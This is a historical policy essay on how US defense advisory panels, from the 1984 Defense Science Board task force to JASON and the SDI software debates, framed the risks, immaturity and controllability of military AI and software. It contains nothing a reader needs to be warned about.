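# How defense science advisory bodies have framed AI risk since the 1980s

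## The advisory bodies and how their reports reach policy

Defense science advisory bodies are panels of outside scientists, engineers and executives who study technical questions for the US Department of Defense. The department, called the Pentagon here, also uses the name Department of War in its 2026 documents. These panels have written about artificial intelligence (AI) since the early 1980s. The Defense Science Board reported on it in 1984, when the leading programs ran on if-then rules collected from human specialists. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, reviewed neural networks in 2017. The Defense Innovation Board drafted ethical principles for military AI in 2019. The National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body set up by Congress, gave its final report in 2021.

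Each panel's framing of AI risk, meaning what kind of problem it took the risk to be, strongly influenced which remedies looked relevant. If the main problem is that the technology is immature, it makes sense to fund research and delay fielding it, but delay is dangerous if the main problem is that a rival might field it first.

Some of the vocabulary comes from the panels. JASON used "AI" to mean the ability of computers to perform particular tasks that people do with their brains. It distinguished this from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a humanlike capacity to pursue long-term goals and act with purpose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the 2017 report. JASON also complained about the word "autonomy", which can mean freedom of will or merely the ability to follow a complicated set of rules in response to sensor readings. The Pentagon's usage is much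 closer to the second meaning, with autonomy being a system's delegated ability to choose actions within limits that people set. Controllability is broader and concerns whether people can predict, correct and stop what a system does, including when it errs or resists. A system with very little autonomy can still be hard to control if nobody can foresee its mistakes.

### Who sits on the panels and who sends them questions

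JASON dates from the 1950s. It had about 70 members in May 2026, according to *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a Pentagon contracting notice carried by HigherGov, a database of federal contracts. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research contractor, has managed it under a Pentagon contract. The members insist on choosing their own colleagues, and FAS considers this the main safeguard of the group's independence, because no administration can fill the seats with allies. Any government agency can order a study. It does so by placing a task order, in effect a small contract of its own, under the Pentagon's umbrella contract, according to an official cited in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019). The Central Intelligence Agency and the Census Bureau have both ordered studies. The agency that pays for a study, known as its sponsor, supplies the question,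 largely controls who reads the answer, and has no general duty to act on it.

The Defense Science Board (DSB) was much closer to the Pentagon. According to its own history, it first met in September 1956, with 25 members, after a government reform commission had called for a standing committee of outstanding scientists to look out for "radically new weapons systems". Its past members include the economist Thomas Schelling, the computer scientists Frederick Brooks and Ivan Sutherland, and two men who also served as secretary of defense, William Perry and Ashton Carter. The May 2022 *DSB Charter* allowed up to 40 members. The secretary or deputy secretary of defense appointed them, after the under secretary for research and engineering had reviewed the candidates with the Pentagon's White House liaison. Members served without pay and gave their own judgment. Only the secretary, deputy secretary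 and under secretary could assign the board a task. Its advice went up through the under secretary, who "may act upon" it, but the charter did not oblige anyone to reply.

The *Charter* (2020) of the Defense Innovation Board (DIB) uses much the same wording, but the DIB differed in its membership and purpose. It had at most 20 members, whose qualifications included having run a large private company, brought new technology into a big organization, or earned a distinguished academic record. Their job was to "accelerate innovation adoption" at the Pentagon. It is a little surprising that a board chartered to speed up adoption produced the Pentagon's best-known statement of AI ethics.

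Congress can also create its own panel for a single job. The Section 809 Panel (2019), named after a section of the fiscal 2016 defense authorization act, had 18 members and two years to find ways to streamline defense procurement. The National Security Commission on AI was a similar temporary body. Congress sets the question for these panels, so the Pentagon cannot veto what they study. A commission can publish its unclassified findings under its own name. Its recommendations are not binding until Congress or the Pentagon adopts them, but a panel that reports to legislators can give them draft legislation, and the Section 809 Panel's task included proposing changes to statute.

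### From a charge to a statute

A DSB study began with a memo from the under secretary setting out the terms of reference, the questions a task force was to answer. The Pentagon then approved the task force's members, who could come from the board or from outside it. A Pentagon employee, the designated federal officer, called each meeting, approved its agenda, attended throughout and could adjourn it. The task force had to report its conclusions to the full board rather than directly to officials, and the board had to discuss them in an open meeting unless a legal exemption allowed a closed one. The study usually produced formal briefings and a written report with findings, recommendations and a suggested plan for carrying them out. Security rules determined how much of this material the public could see.

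After that, whether a report affected policy depended on whether someone with authority wanted its recommendations. A DSB task force on how the Pentagon designs and buys software published its full report in February 2018, and Congress acted on it within months. Section 868 of the fiscal 2019 defense authorization act, as reproduced by the federal contracting reference site Wifcon, gave the secretary of defense 18 months to start implementing "each recommendation" of the task force, with some exceptions. The Pentagon can also adopt recommendations through a directive, its own form of standing order. The board studied the structure of the department's scientific advisory bodies in about 1960, and a directive of April 1961 put its report into effect. Officials can also follow a recommendation by asking for money, which leaves a record in a budget request.

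Many reports drew less response. For several years around 2010, *DSB Reports*, the Defense Science Board's public list of its work, had a column for feedback from the Pentagon. Many rows have only a dash in that column. The row for the board's 2012 study of autonomy, a subject that touched every military service, lists only the Navy.

A sponsor's instructions shape an advisory body's findings from the start. On October 4, 2023, the under secretary, Heidi Shyu, ordered a task force on generative AI, meaning programs that produce text or images from a prompt. The Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference* (2023) gave its subject as balancing security, reliability and technological advantage. Inside Defense reported that the same memo stated the department's intention to "understand, utilize and incorporate GAI for both offensive and defensive use". So the sponsor had already decided to adopt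 the technology. The task force had plenty of room to work out how to use it more safely but rather little to ask whether some uses should wait, even though the Space Force had temporarily banned such tools at the time. Advisers can always object to the question, but they have to be willing to do so in a report the sponsor ordered. If the report contains no such objection, readers cannot tell whether the task force considered one.

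Most readers cannot check in this case, because only holders of a government access card can open the task force's final briefing, dated February 2025. All 23 other studies on the board's list since January 2020 have at least a public executive summary.

JASON's sponsors have similar power over release, and they have used it to withhold unclassified reports. The Department of Agriculture refused to release a 2016 JASON report on evaluating crop production, on the ground that it was part of the department's internal deliberations. Another JASON study, ordered by Congress, examined how plutonium ages in nuclear weapons. It was awkward for its sponsor, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which wanted to make new weapon cores. The cover of the unclassified summary, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), restricts distribution to the NNSA and its contractors. When campaigners requested the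 summary under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency blacked out the entire document, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026). An unredacted copy came out in August 2026, and the same organization argued in *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) that the findings undercut the agency's claim of urgency. JASON found the cores "aging slowly", but it also encouraged the agency to keep building up its capacity to make new ones, as Liang (2026) reported in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*.

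### What has become of the bodies

In 2019 the Pentagon tried to drop JASON. The group's umbrella contract was due to expire on March 31, and the Pentagon had already taken bids for a new five-year one. On March 28 it canceled the competition. It offered a contract for a single study instead, which would not let other agencies order work. The official Aftergood cited did not know the reason, and the office of the under secretary for research and engineering would not discuss it. *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (Defense News, 2019) reports that the department confirmed the decision but did not rule out using the group again.

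The NNSA temporarily sponsored JASON. Congress then overruled the Pentagon in the defense act signed on December 20, 2019, which ordered the department to bring the group back under an arrangement like the old one, open to other agencies, as Defense Daily reported. Legislators also expected the contract to move from the research office that had let it lapse to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, according to FAS (2019). The Pentagon complied reluctantly, requesting no money for JASON in the following year's budget, and the House added $3 million for overhead.

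A new contract with MITRE followed in February 2021. HigherGov lists it (HQ003421D0010) with a ceiling of about $47 million and a single bidder. The Pentagon later extended the ordering period from March to August 27, 2026, and in May it was looking for a university-affiliated or federally funded research center to manage the program next. JASON has relied on a series of separate contracts and has survived mostly because Congress wanted it to.

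The Navy had meanwhile closed its long-standing Naval Research Advisory Committee. Representative Jim Cooper raised the closure at the April 2019 hearing where the JASON decision became public. In 2023 the Department of Defense announced a replacement, the Department of the Navy Science and Technology Board.

On January 29, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the merger of the DSB and the DIB, which no longer exist as separate bodies. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) presented the merger as an end to "indecisive overlapping groups". The Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Charter* (2026), filed on February 25, allows the new body up to 40 members, compared with a combined 60 for its two predecessors. The merger did not lower estimated costs. The new charter puts contract and travel costs at about $6.6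 million a year, while the older charters estimated operating costs of $3.7 million for the DSB and $1.75 million for the DIB.

The formal powers barely changed. The new Science, Technology, and Innovation Board works on written tasks from the secretary, the deputy or the under secretary, who still "may act" on its recommendations. According to its website, the under secretary directs the topics through terms of reference for each study. One of its two permanent subcommittees looks for options that would "ensure U.S. operational dominance" and the other deals with innovation. When the Department of War announced a second round of appointments, bringing the total to 33, the first assignments it listed were a missile test site in the Pacific and the Pentagon's delivery of software. At least three of the 33 had been on the DSB a decade earlier. The Department of War closed the board's meeting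 of May 12 to 14 to the public.

The loss of a second board may affect advice on AI risk more than any clause in the charter. The department said it wanted "one voice for innovation" in place of competing recommendations. But a board of weapons scientists and a board of technology executives are likely to worry about different risks, and an official who heard from both had some chance of noticing where they differed.

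### Telling whether a framing lasted

A framing "carried" if its requirement or wording stands in a directive, law or strategy now in force. It "dropped out" if an earlier charge or report raised it and later policy has no counterpart. The 18-month deadline in the fiscal 2019 software law passed long ago, so a recommendation from that report counts as carried only if a rule now in force still requires it. Absence from a single document is not enough to show that a framing dropped out. For example, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention the ethical principles that the DIB proposed and the department adopted in 2020, as Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) pointed out. The omission suggests that the principles dropped out, but they could still be binding through another order.

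Shared wording also does not prove influence. Officials brief the panels that advise them, and a panel may repeat a phrase already in use in the department. Perry and Carter each served on the DSB and also ran the department that received its reports, so they could have carried ideas in either direction. The evidence for influence is stronger where a law names the report, as section 868 does, or where a panel's unusual term appears in a later directive.

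Secrecy mainly makes it harder to show that a concern has dropped out of policy. According to FAS, most of JASON's products are classified or otherwise restricted, and the DSB's full 2020 report on countering autonomous systems is not public either. A concern that seems to have disappeared from Pentagon policy may remain in a classified annex, so "dropped out" can only mean that it no longer appears in published policy.

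## Immature technology: the Defense Science Board in 1984

The scientists and retired officers who studied military AI for the Defense Science Board in 1983 and 1984 worried mainly that the Pentagon would trust it too early. What they called machine intelligence consisted mostly of rule-based programs known as expert systems. An expert system keeps its rules and facts in a "knowledge base", separate from the program logic that applies them, so non-programmers can read the rules. A few industries had begun to use such programs, but nobody had shown that they could keep up with a battle.

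### High hopes, 1981 to 1983

The board itself had helped to raise expectations. In its *1981 Summer Study Panel on Technology Base* (1981), a group led by George Heilmeier looked for technologies that could improve some military capability roughly tenfold in the 1990s. Heilmeier was a Texas Instruments executive who had earlier run the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk research. The panel chose 17 technologies and ranked them by dividing each one's total opportunity score by its total risk score. Members rated each technology high, moderate or low (9, 4 or 1 points) on nine kinds of opportunity and eight kinds of risk.

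The panel ranked machine intelligence third on opportunity and seventh overall, and did not list it among the ten least risky technologies. Salisbury (2020) writes in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* that the board ranked AI second, but the panel's own tables do not support this. The panel wanted to raise annual funding for machine intelligence from $13.2 million to $20 million.

"Risk" in this exercise meant the chance that a technology would arrive late, cost too much or run into bureaucratic resistance. None of the eight criteria covered what a working system might do wrong. The panel did warn that DARPA's research program had outgrown the staff's ability to manage it.

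Two years later DARPA proposed a much larger program in *Strategic Computing* (1983), at an estimated cost of about $600 million over five years, starting with $50 million in fiscal 1984. It chose three demonstration projects: a self-driving land vehicle, a "pilot's associate" to advise a combat pilot, and a battle management system to help the commander of a carrier group plan and direct a fight. In the longer term, DARPA imagined "completely autonomous" land, sea and air vehicles for reconnaissance and attack missions.

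DARPA based its case on the rigidity of existing computers, which it illustrated with an example from a recent conflict. One side used a computer-controlled radar to track aircraft. The other side owned the same radar and worked out how to confuse it. Four aircraft approached together, then split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Programmers back home needed several days to write a fix and fly it out to the radar sites. DARPA concluded that the military needed machines that could adapt to the unexpected.

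The need to win support also partly shaped the plan. According to Salisbury, Congress had made the money conditional on concrete objectives and milestones, so DARPA rewrote a May 1983 draft around military applications. Salisbury adds that alarm over Japan's new computing program made politicians easier to persuade. The resulting timetable depended on scheduled breakthroughs. In 1984 the computer scientist Severo Ornstein and his coauthors attributed the plan to "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism" and the usual exaggeration of scientific proposals.

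### A charge that assumed the machines would arrive

The board's task force had started work before DARPA finished its plan. Richard DeLauer, the under secretary for research and engineering, chartered it in January 1983 under Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist and president of Rockefeller University who had also worked on DENDRAL, an early expert system for chemistry. In a memo reprinted in the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), DeLauer told members to assume that compact, powerful supercomputers would be available by the 1990s. They did not need to examine how to build them. He wanted a list of high-priority applications, an estimate of their effect on military missions, advice on introducing them, an investment strategy, and any changes needed in the Pentagon, industry and universities. He came closest to asking about failure when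 he told members to consider problems of acquisition, training, operations and maintenance.

DARPA was closely involved throughout. Its director, Robert Cooper, sponsored the study, and one of its program managers served as executive secretary. In June 1983 the members agreed with Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, to consider ideas that could be demonstrated in the 1990s as well as systems the services could field by then. The Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Supercomputer Applications Meeting Minutes* (1983) record that this would "substantially broaden" the group's horizons. The change also let in more speculative ideas. Lederberg tried to keep some distance from DARPA. According to the board's August 1983 minutes, he said the group should take DARPA's program into account but that its recommendations should stand on their own merit.

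DeLauer had asked for a final report by October 15, 1983. DARPA's plan is dated October 28, the day the task force visited MIT and the MITRE Corporation. The task force did not brief the full board until May 1984, and its report came out that December. By then it was largely commenting on a decision already made. When the board's chairman, Charles Fowler, forwarded the report in January 1985, he noted that DARPA had already taken up three of the recommended applications. But all three were in DARPA's plan nearly seven months before the full board heard any recommendations, so the overlap is poor evidence that the advisers influenced the agency.

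### From the laboratory to the battlefield

The task force picked seven applications for further study: autonomous vehicles, battle management, the pilot's associate, electronic warfare, ballistic missile defense, warfare simulation and logistics. It called DARPA "absolutely right" to drive the research with specific problems. Then it listed four misconceptions that the plan might encourage.

The first misconception was that the program would produce "smart weapons", when it was a plan for developing technology. The second was that it would produce prototypes that troops could use. It would produce only demonstrations, and the services would have to do much of the remaining work. The third was that anyone knew exactly how to make a computer see well enough to drive cross-country, follow a pilot's ordinary speech, or make sense of a changing battle. Computer scientists could do only "primitive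 toy problems" in each area. Finally, readers might suppose that faster hardware would solve these problems. The members thought the machine intelligence techniques were the slowest part of the job, followed by building and debugging enormous programs.

This advice was unusually useful because it named particular abilities that nobody had, so an official could check later whether anyone had acquired them. The Defense Science Board task force also quantified how much progress was still needed. The last column of the table below multiplies the task force's rule counts by its estimate that expert systems had until recently cost about $1,000 per rule to build.

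| Setting | Items in database | Rules | Time to respond | Cost of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | 10,000 | 100 | 1 day | $100,000 |
| Battlefield, life or death | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 second | $10 million |

The members thought that a real system might need 100,000 rules, which would cost $100 million at $1,000 per rule. DARPA planned to spend $95 million on all of Strategic Computing in fiscal 1985. The price per rule is only a rough guide, since better tools could lower it, but interacting rules would take longer to test as their number grew. Still, the task force had good reason to warn that collecting rules might cost more than all the hardware and other software combined. It remarked drily that the job required "nothing more than a full rational understanding" of the human behavior being copied.

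Sufficient speed was just as far off. The members could foresee computers ten thousand times faster than those of 1984, but even these would need about 8.6 seconds for the laboratory problem that then took a day. That was still too slow, and the battlefield problem had a hundred times as many rules and a thousand times as much data.

In July 1983 the members had judged that current technology limited rule-based systems to about 1,500 rules. According to the board's minutes for that month, they suspected that the eventual limit would be the difficulty of getting rules out of experts, not computing power. John Cushman, a retired Army general on the task force, argued that the deeper problem was that modern combined warfare on land and in the air had no real experts, because nobody had experience of it. Expert systems worked in fields such as medicine, where people had built up expertise through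 long practice. He proposed using realistic war games to produce experts whose decisions programmers could then study.

The task force called for more research into programs that would read text, understand it and revise their own knowledge bases "without the constant presence of a human reader". Such programs would directly reduce the cost, but they would also remove the person who had looked at each rule before it was added. The task force did not say who would check the rules a program wrote for itself.

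### Signed disagreements

Members could not agree on how soon the technology would work, or on whether excitement about it would distort the next decade's purchases. Lederberg therefore printed many of their views as signed appendices, each with a warning that it was not the group's view.

Charles Herzfeld, a vice president at ITT, was among the optimists. He and two coauthors described aircraft that would find and attack high-value targets on their own, and land vehicles that would do the same to tanks and command posts. They saw the main benefit as sparing soldiers and expensive crewed vehicles from enemy fire. They thought a land vehicle traveling at up to 60 kilometers an hour was possible within ten years. In June 1983 the task force had heard that one would move at about a mile an hour with existing computers. According to the minutes of the next meeting, members agreed that the ground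 was the hardest environment, because a vehicle there was always in danger of hitting a tree or going into a ditch.

Robert Everett, the president of MITRE, accepted that autonomous machines would matter one day, but he doubted that a thousandfold increase in computing power would help much. He pointed to SAGE, the air defense network of the 1950s, which had tracked aircraft and directed interceptors on a computer that ran fewer than 100,000 instructions a second. He thought the military lacked a good understanding of the problems it wanted to automate, and he called it "both unreasonable and dangerous" to suggest that AI might solve problems people did not understand themselves.

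Everett wanted to start by automating the routine work of support staff in the field. They did a great deal of it and were expensive to feed, move and protect, so a modest program that replaced some of them would pay off quickly. DARPA's aim of replacing the most expert people first troubled him. He also wanted to keep enough humans in the system to improvise when events did not go to plan.

Frederick Brooks backed Everett in a letter of May 1984. He had found only two or perhaps three expert systems in operational use after twenty years of AI research, and he feared that heavy funding would waste "a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not yet ready to be solved. In a separate appendix on microcomputers, he had made what he called a heretical assertion that cheap, powerful, general-purpose microcomputers, spread widely through the forces, would do more for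 American defense in the 1990s than any AI machine. He considered them certain to work and expected the commercial market to pay for much of the software.

Brooks also reviewed DARPA's three projects. He liked the pilot's associate, provided that a modest version went into real aircraft as soon as possible. He thought the land vehicle was of "most doubtful" value even if someone could build it, and he called battle management a poor candidate because the commander's mind "should be the last target for replacement". Brooks endorsed the report, but he rejected two of the three projects that its main text had praised. The executive summary does not mention his objections.

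Even the list of seven applications was in some doubt. William Perry and Duane Adams, who wrote the appendix on missile defense, concluded that a missile defense system did not appear to need machine intelligence to do its basic job.

### What the task force said about control

The strongest passage on controllability in the Defense Science Board report concerns ordinary software. The members wrote that many programs were already "too complex for any single person to understand" and that too much of the documentation existed only in the author's head. They added that some programmers had an incentive to keep it there because it made them indispensable. The members also worried about "malicious subversion". Many people had access to the object code, the form of a program that the machine runs, and a supervisor would find alterations very hard to detect.

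The task force proposed using AI to solve this problem. One kind of expert system would write and debug programs. Another would translate object code back into a specification that people could audit, and would flag any passage it could not interpret for closer inspection. The task force thought this might be the most important use of expert systems, since every other application depended on sound software. The idea was sensible, but people would have to trust the automated auditor. The members had noticed that high-level programming languages concentrate the "burden of authenticity" on the language and its implementation. The same burden would fall on the auditor, and they did not discuss how anyone would audit it.

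The task force also wrote that "computers are decision-aids, not weapons". It meant that because computers assist decisions, engineers should develop them together with the commanders who will use them. Out of context, the phrase looks like a limit on what the military should delegate, but the task force did not turn it into a rule, and it printed Herzfeld's proposals for vehicles that would choose and attack targets on their own.

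Members reported "substantial debate" about the usefulness of autonomous vehicles in combat, whether in the air, on land or under the sea. They set the matter aside as beyond their charge and suggested a full study of each type. This was the one dispute that might have required them to settle how much to delegate, but it was about whether the vehicles would be useful. Everett, for instance, wanted more intelligence aboard remotely piloted aircraft so that they would depend less on a radio link that an enemy could jam. He did not weigh the effect on a person's ability to intervene, which depends on the same link.

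The report does not explain how an operator would notice that an expert system was wrong, overrule it in time, or recall an autonomous vehicle after launch. The members set no testing standard that a system had to meet before it could use force, and they did not require any decision to stay with a person. They also did not consider machines that might pursue their own goals or resist correction. This last omission is understandable because their programs followed rules that people had written, and a survey of the services' AI projects in the appendices found none on learning. The other omissions are harder to excuse because autonomous weapons were on the list of applications.

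DARPA had been franker than the task force about the problem of control, even though it was asking for money. In its plan, DARPA acknowledged that commanders were particularly concerned about how autonomous systems would behave in the transition from peace to hostilities, when the rules for using force can change quickly. It also expected missile defense to rely almost completely on automation. The task force did not take up the commanders' concern in its main text, probably because DeLauer had asked it where to use the technology. Perry and Adams came closest, suggesting that rule-based programs might make a missile defense system's rules of engagement easier to change as world tensions rose or fell.

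### What Strategic Computing delivered

The skeptics were mostly right about the timing. According to Salisbury, DARPA spent over $1 billion on the program between 1983 and 1993. The program's AI goals had disappeared by 1990. Managers drafting a plan for a second phase moved "machine intelligence" from its own category into "software", but they never released the plan.

The pilot's associate consisted of five expert systems, covering mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. A history of the project by the Good Science Project, a science policy organization, describes a simulated flight in March 1988 in which Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan, advised on evasive action and released flares. The system needed 180 minutes of computing for the 30-minute flight. The Air Force was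 pleased enough to aim for a version that could fly missions within three years, and another demonstration followed in November 1989. By about 1991 it was clear that the system would never enter service.

Brooks had favored this project, so his judgment of individual projects was less reliable than his general pessimism. However, DARPA and the Air Force did not follow his advice to put a simple version into working aircraft early and improve it from there.

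The autonomous land vehicle depended on machine vision. Researchers made progress on particular vision tasks but never produced the general capability DARPA wanted. Their programs could not interpret images as fast or as accurately as people, and a vision system built for navigation could not be reused in a factory. Battle management depended partly on programs that handled ordinary language. These programs and speech recognition did better, and both moved into military and commercial use.

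The task force was right that faster hardware would not be enough. Computing power grew about as quickly as DARPA's planners had hoped, according to the Good Science Project, and general-purpose AI still did not appear. But the task force's table, which measured the gap between laboratory and battlefield in data, rules and seconds, left out an important part of the difficulty. Many of the programs, like DARPA's radar, failed because they did not work outside the setting their designers had prepared for.

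Funding cuts make this verdict less certain. At the end of 1985 Congress ordered cuts that took $47.5 million from DARPA's budget, and a deficit-reduction law brought more. Some projects might have gone further with steadier funding, although Salisbury reports that the program's new manager, Saul Amarel, already thought the goal of general AI was too ambitious when he arrived in 1985.

Immaturity also becomes a weaker reason for caution as the technology improves. The 1984 list of things nobody knew exactly how to do included understanding a pilot's speech. By 1987 researchers at Carnegie Mellon had a program that recognized 1,000 words in real time with more than 90 percent accuracy. This was a real advance, though well short of understanding free conversation in a noisy cockpit. The task force had left no guidance on what a pilot should let such a system do once it worked.

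## Trust in a system that cannot be fully tested: missile defense software

The Defense Science Board's 1984 task force asked whether machine intelligence was ready for military use. Six months after its report came out, another group of Pentagon advisers disagreed about whether anyone could trust a computer system whose first full trial would be a nuclear war, a problem that mature technology might not solve.

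The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research program that grew out of President Ronald Reagan's call in March 1983 for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) gives the timing of an attack. A long-range missile burns its engines for only a few minutes, and during this boost phase it is large, fragile and easy to see. It then releases about ten warheads, and probably decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Once they reenter the atmosphere, the defender may have as little as 40 seconds. Planners wanted satellites and ground-based rockets to attack the missiles and warheads in every phase. Battle management, the computing that assigns sensors and weapons to targets during an attack, would coordinate them.

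James Fletcher led an early Pentagon study of missile defense in 1983, and his team saw software as a serious difficulty. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress, quotes the team's warning that the programming "far exceeds in complexity and difficulty" anything yet done in civil or military software. Adams's 1990 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, reports that the team expected about 10 million lines of code. The team also told the Pentagon not to design the weapons first and add the software afterwards.

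### Parnas's argument

The SDI office asked nine scientists, at $1,000 a day each, to work out what computing the missile defense would need. One of them, David Parnas, attended the first meeting and resigned on June 28, 1985, as Mohr (1985) reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*. Parnas did not object to weapons work; he had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft and still advised the Navy. His resignation came with eight short essays, which journals then published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

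He began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. In systems described by continuous mathematics, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so an engineer who has tested two loads can be fairly sure about the loads in between. A program moves among a vast number of separate states, and a tiny change in the input can send it down a path that nobody has tried. Testing every path is impractical even for simple programs. The Office of Technology Assessment cites a calculation that checking every sum an eight-digit calculator can do, at one a second, would take about 1.3 billion years. Programmers therefore release software once they are finding new errors slowly enough, and fix the rest as users run into them.

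Parnas then listed six features of missile defense that would make this ordinary method fail.

1. Nobody can know the targets in advance. Programmers have to assume how enemy missiles and decoys will behave before they can decide how often to read a sensor, how to filter out noise and how to recognize a warhead. An enemy who changes that behavior on the day of battle can turn a small mistaken assumption into a fatal one.
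2. Nobody can know which parts of the defense will still be working. An attacker will jam links and destroy equipment. Parnas had seen programs cope with such damage only where engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, where failures were rare and independent, where the system had spare capacity, and where a late answer did no lasting harm. Missile defense met none of these conditions.
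3. Nobody can test the system realistically before using it. Even a minor change to aircraft software required ground tests and then flights that came close to battle conditions, and errors still turned up in combat.
4. People will have little time to intervene and none to repair the program. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and debugging notes covered the walls of computer trucks used in Vietnam. Parnas thought software became reliable only through such repairs, and a nuclear attack would be over too soon for them.
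5. The program must meet absolute deadlines without anyone knowing the heaviest load it will face. Engineers normally build a schedule around the worst case, but here the enemy would choose the worst case.
6. The software would be the largest ever attempted. It would join many weapons and sensors, each with its own complex program, and different teams would keep changing them.

He concluded that the country would "never be able to believe, with any confidence" that it had succeeded. The third and fourth premises support this conclusion most strongly, because they rule out rehearsal and repair, the two usual ways of gaining confidence in a program. The first premise weakens the obvious substitute, simulating the attack on a computer, because a simulated enemy behaves as its programmers expect.

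This argument allows that the defense might work even if nobody had good reason to trust its software. Parnas sometimes went further, writing that many computer scientists believed such systems "cannot be built" and that he could not do the job himself even with unlimited resources. His premises give much stronger support to the claim that nobody could justifiably trust the software than to the claim that nobody could build it, and his opponents mostly attacked the second claim.

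He also questioned the advice the Pentagon was paying for, writing that none of the panel's members had built real battle management software and that all stood to profit if the program continued. Commander James Offutt, the SDI official who received his resignation, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable. Offutt said the panel's job was to find new techniques, and he was convinced simulation could provide realistic tests.

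### The case against rule-based AI

Some planners hoped that artificial intelligence would overcome the software's problems. In a separate essay, Parnas distinguished two meanings of the term. The first covered any program that solved problems that had previously required human intelligence. He admired some of this work but found no common method in it that could be applied to missile defense. The second was the rule-based programming behind expert systems, which he called dangerous.

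He objected to how people built these programs. Experts' rules turned out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Programmers added a new rule whenever they met a case that the old ones did not cover, so they could not predict how the finished program would behave. He trusted such programs even less than badly organized conventional ones. In his experience, researchers showed off the cases their rules handled well and left the others for future work.

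Parnas also asked whether any human could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. If nobody could, programmers would have no expert to copy. On the 1984 task force, John Cushman had made much the same point about modern land and air warfare.

Parnas's examples were weaker than his reasoning. He said that every discussion of successful expert systems cited the same program, which chose the parts for VAX computers, and his claim that it had become a nightmare to maintain came from a paper he had read. But his account of how rules accumulate did not depend on that program. The colleagues who stayed on the panel after he left did not expect AI to solve the problem either.

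### The Eastport panel's reply

The panel continued under Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California, took the name Eastport Study Group, and reported in December 1985. It mainly concluded that computing for a strategic defense was within reach of technology "that could be developed within the next several years". The members accepted much of Parnas's case. They wrote that software of this size would inevitably contain errors, and they expected no breakthrough that would allow 10 million lines to be written without them. They also admitted that no formula could predict whether a large software project would succeed.

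The Eastport Study Group disagreed with him about what to do about these limits. The group argued that if software could not become much more reliable, the Pentagon should design a defense that placed fewer demands on it. The contractors whose designs the group reviewed had instead arranged the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as something to add later for less than five percent of the total cost. Their designs followed the Fletcher study's model, in which every part of the defense shared a complete picture of the battle, although Fletcher's team had offered it only as a baseline for estimating computing needs. The group did not think anyone could build such a system successfully.

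Its members proposed loosening the coordination between parts of the defense. Small battle groups of satellites would choose their own targets using their own sensors, instead of relying on a central program to track every missile and keep two weapons from firing at the same one. The groups would sometimes waste a shot, but they could keep fighting if they lost contact with the center, and an error in one group would not necessarily spread to the others.

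The panel estimated that weapons choosing targets independently would waste a tolerable number of shots, needing only about 20 percent more than a perfectly coordinated system to destroy the same number of missiles. This figure came from a preliminary analysis and simulations and applied only to the boost phase. The panel still wanted tight coordination for central command and for combining nearby sensors' views of the same object. It also wanted the system to share out targets during the long coast through space, so that no area on the ground faced too many warheads at once. The panel conceded that this sharing would be hard to test directly and that engineers would have to rely on simulation.

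The members also proposed loose coordination as an answer to the testing problem. Engineers could test each platform or battle group separately. If each one worked, engineers could infer that the whole defense would work, because the parts were independent. The members pointed out that the United States already trusted its nuclear missiles on this basis, without ever having launched them all together.

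### What sixteen hits in twenty tests can show

The panel illustrated the inference with a missile that had hit its target in 16 of 20 tests. At that 80 percent success rate, a force of 100 such missiles should score about 80 hits. If each missile succeeds or fails independently, the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, is the square root of 100 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 4 hits, so the result will usually be close to 80. With only 20 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60 to just over 90 percent, but more tests would narrow the range.

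Extending the panel's illustration shows how much depends on the missiles failing independently. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that all the missiles share a flaw that appears only in a real attack and makes every one of them miss. The 10 percent is an assumption for the arithmetic, not an estimate from the advisers. The expected number of hits falls from 80 to 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0, or 72.

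| Result from 100 missiles | Independent failures only | With a 10 percent chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected hits | 80 | 72 |
| Standard deviation | 4 | about 24 |
| Chance of 8 hits or fewer | practically zero | 10 percent |

The average falls only modestly, but the chance of hitting nothing rises from almost zero to 10 percent. Buying more missiles does not reduce that chance, which would be the same for a force of 1,000.

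More tests of the same kind would not help either. The 16 hits rule out a flaw that disables every missile under test conditions, because that flaw would have produced no hits. But engineers would be just as likely to see 16 hits in 20 with or without a flaw that appears only in battle, so the tests give them no reason to revise the 10 percent estimate.

Software is especially prone to shared flaws. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that replacing a failed program with a copy produces the same failure under the same conditions. The Eastport panel hoped to avoid this by buying different programs from different vendors. That would help with ordinary coding mistakes, but the panel also called for research into whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same errors. It wanted to build the whole defense around a common core of communication rules. Every vendor would presumably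 also work from the same intelligence about Soviet decoys, so one wrong estimate could mislead them all.

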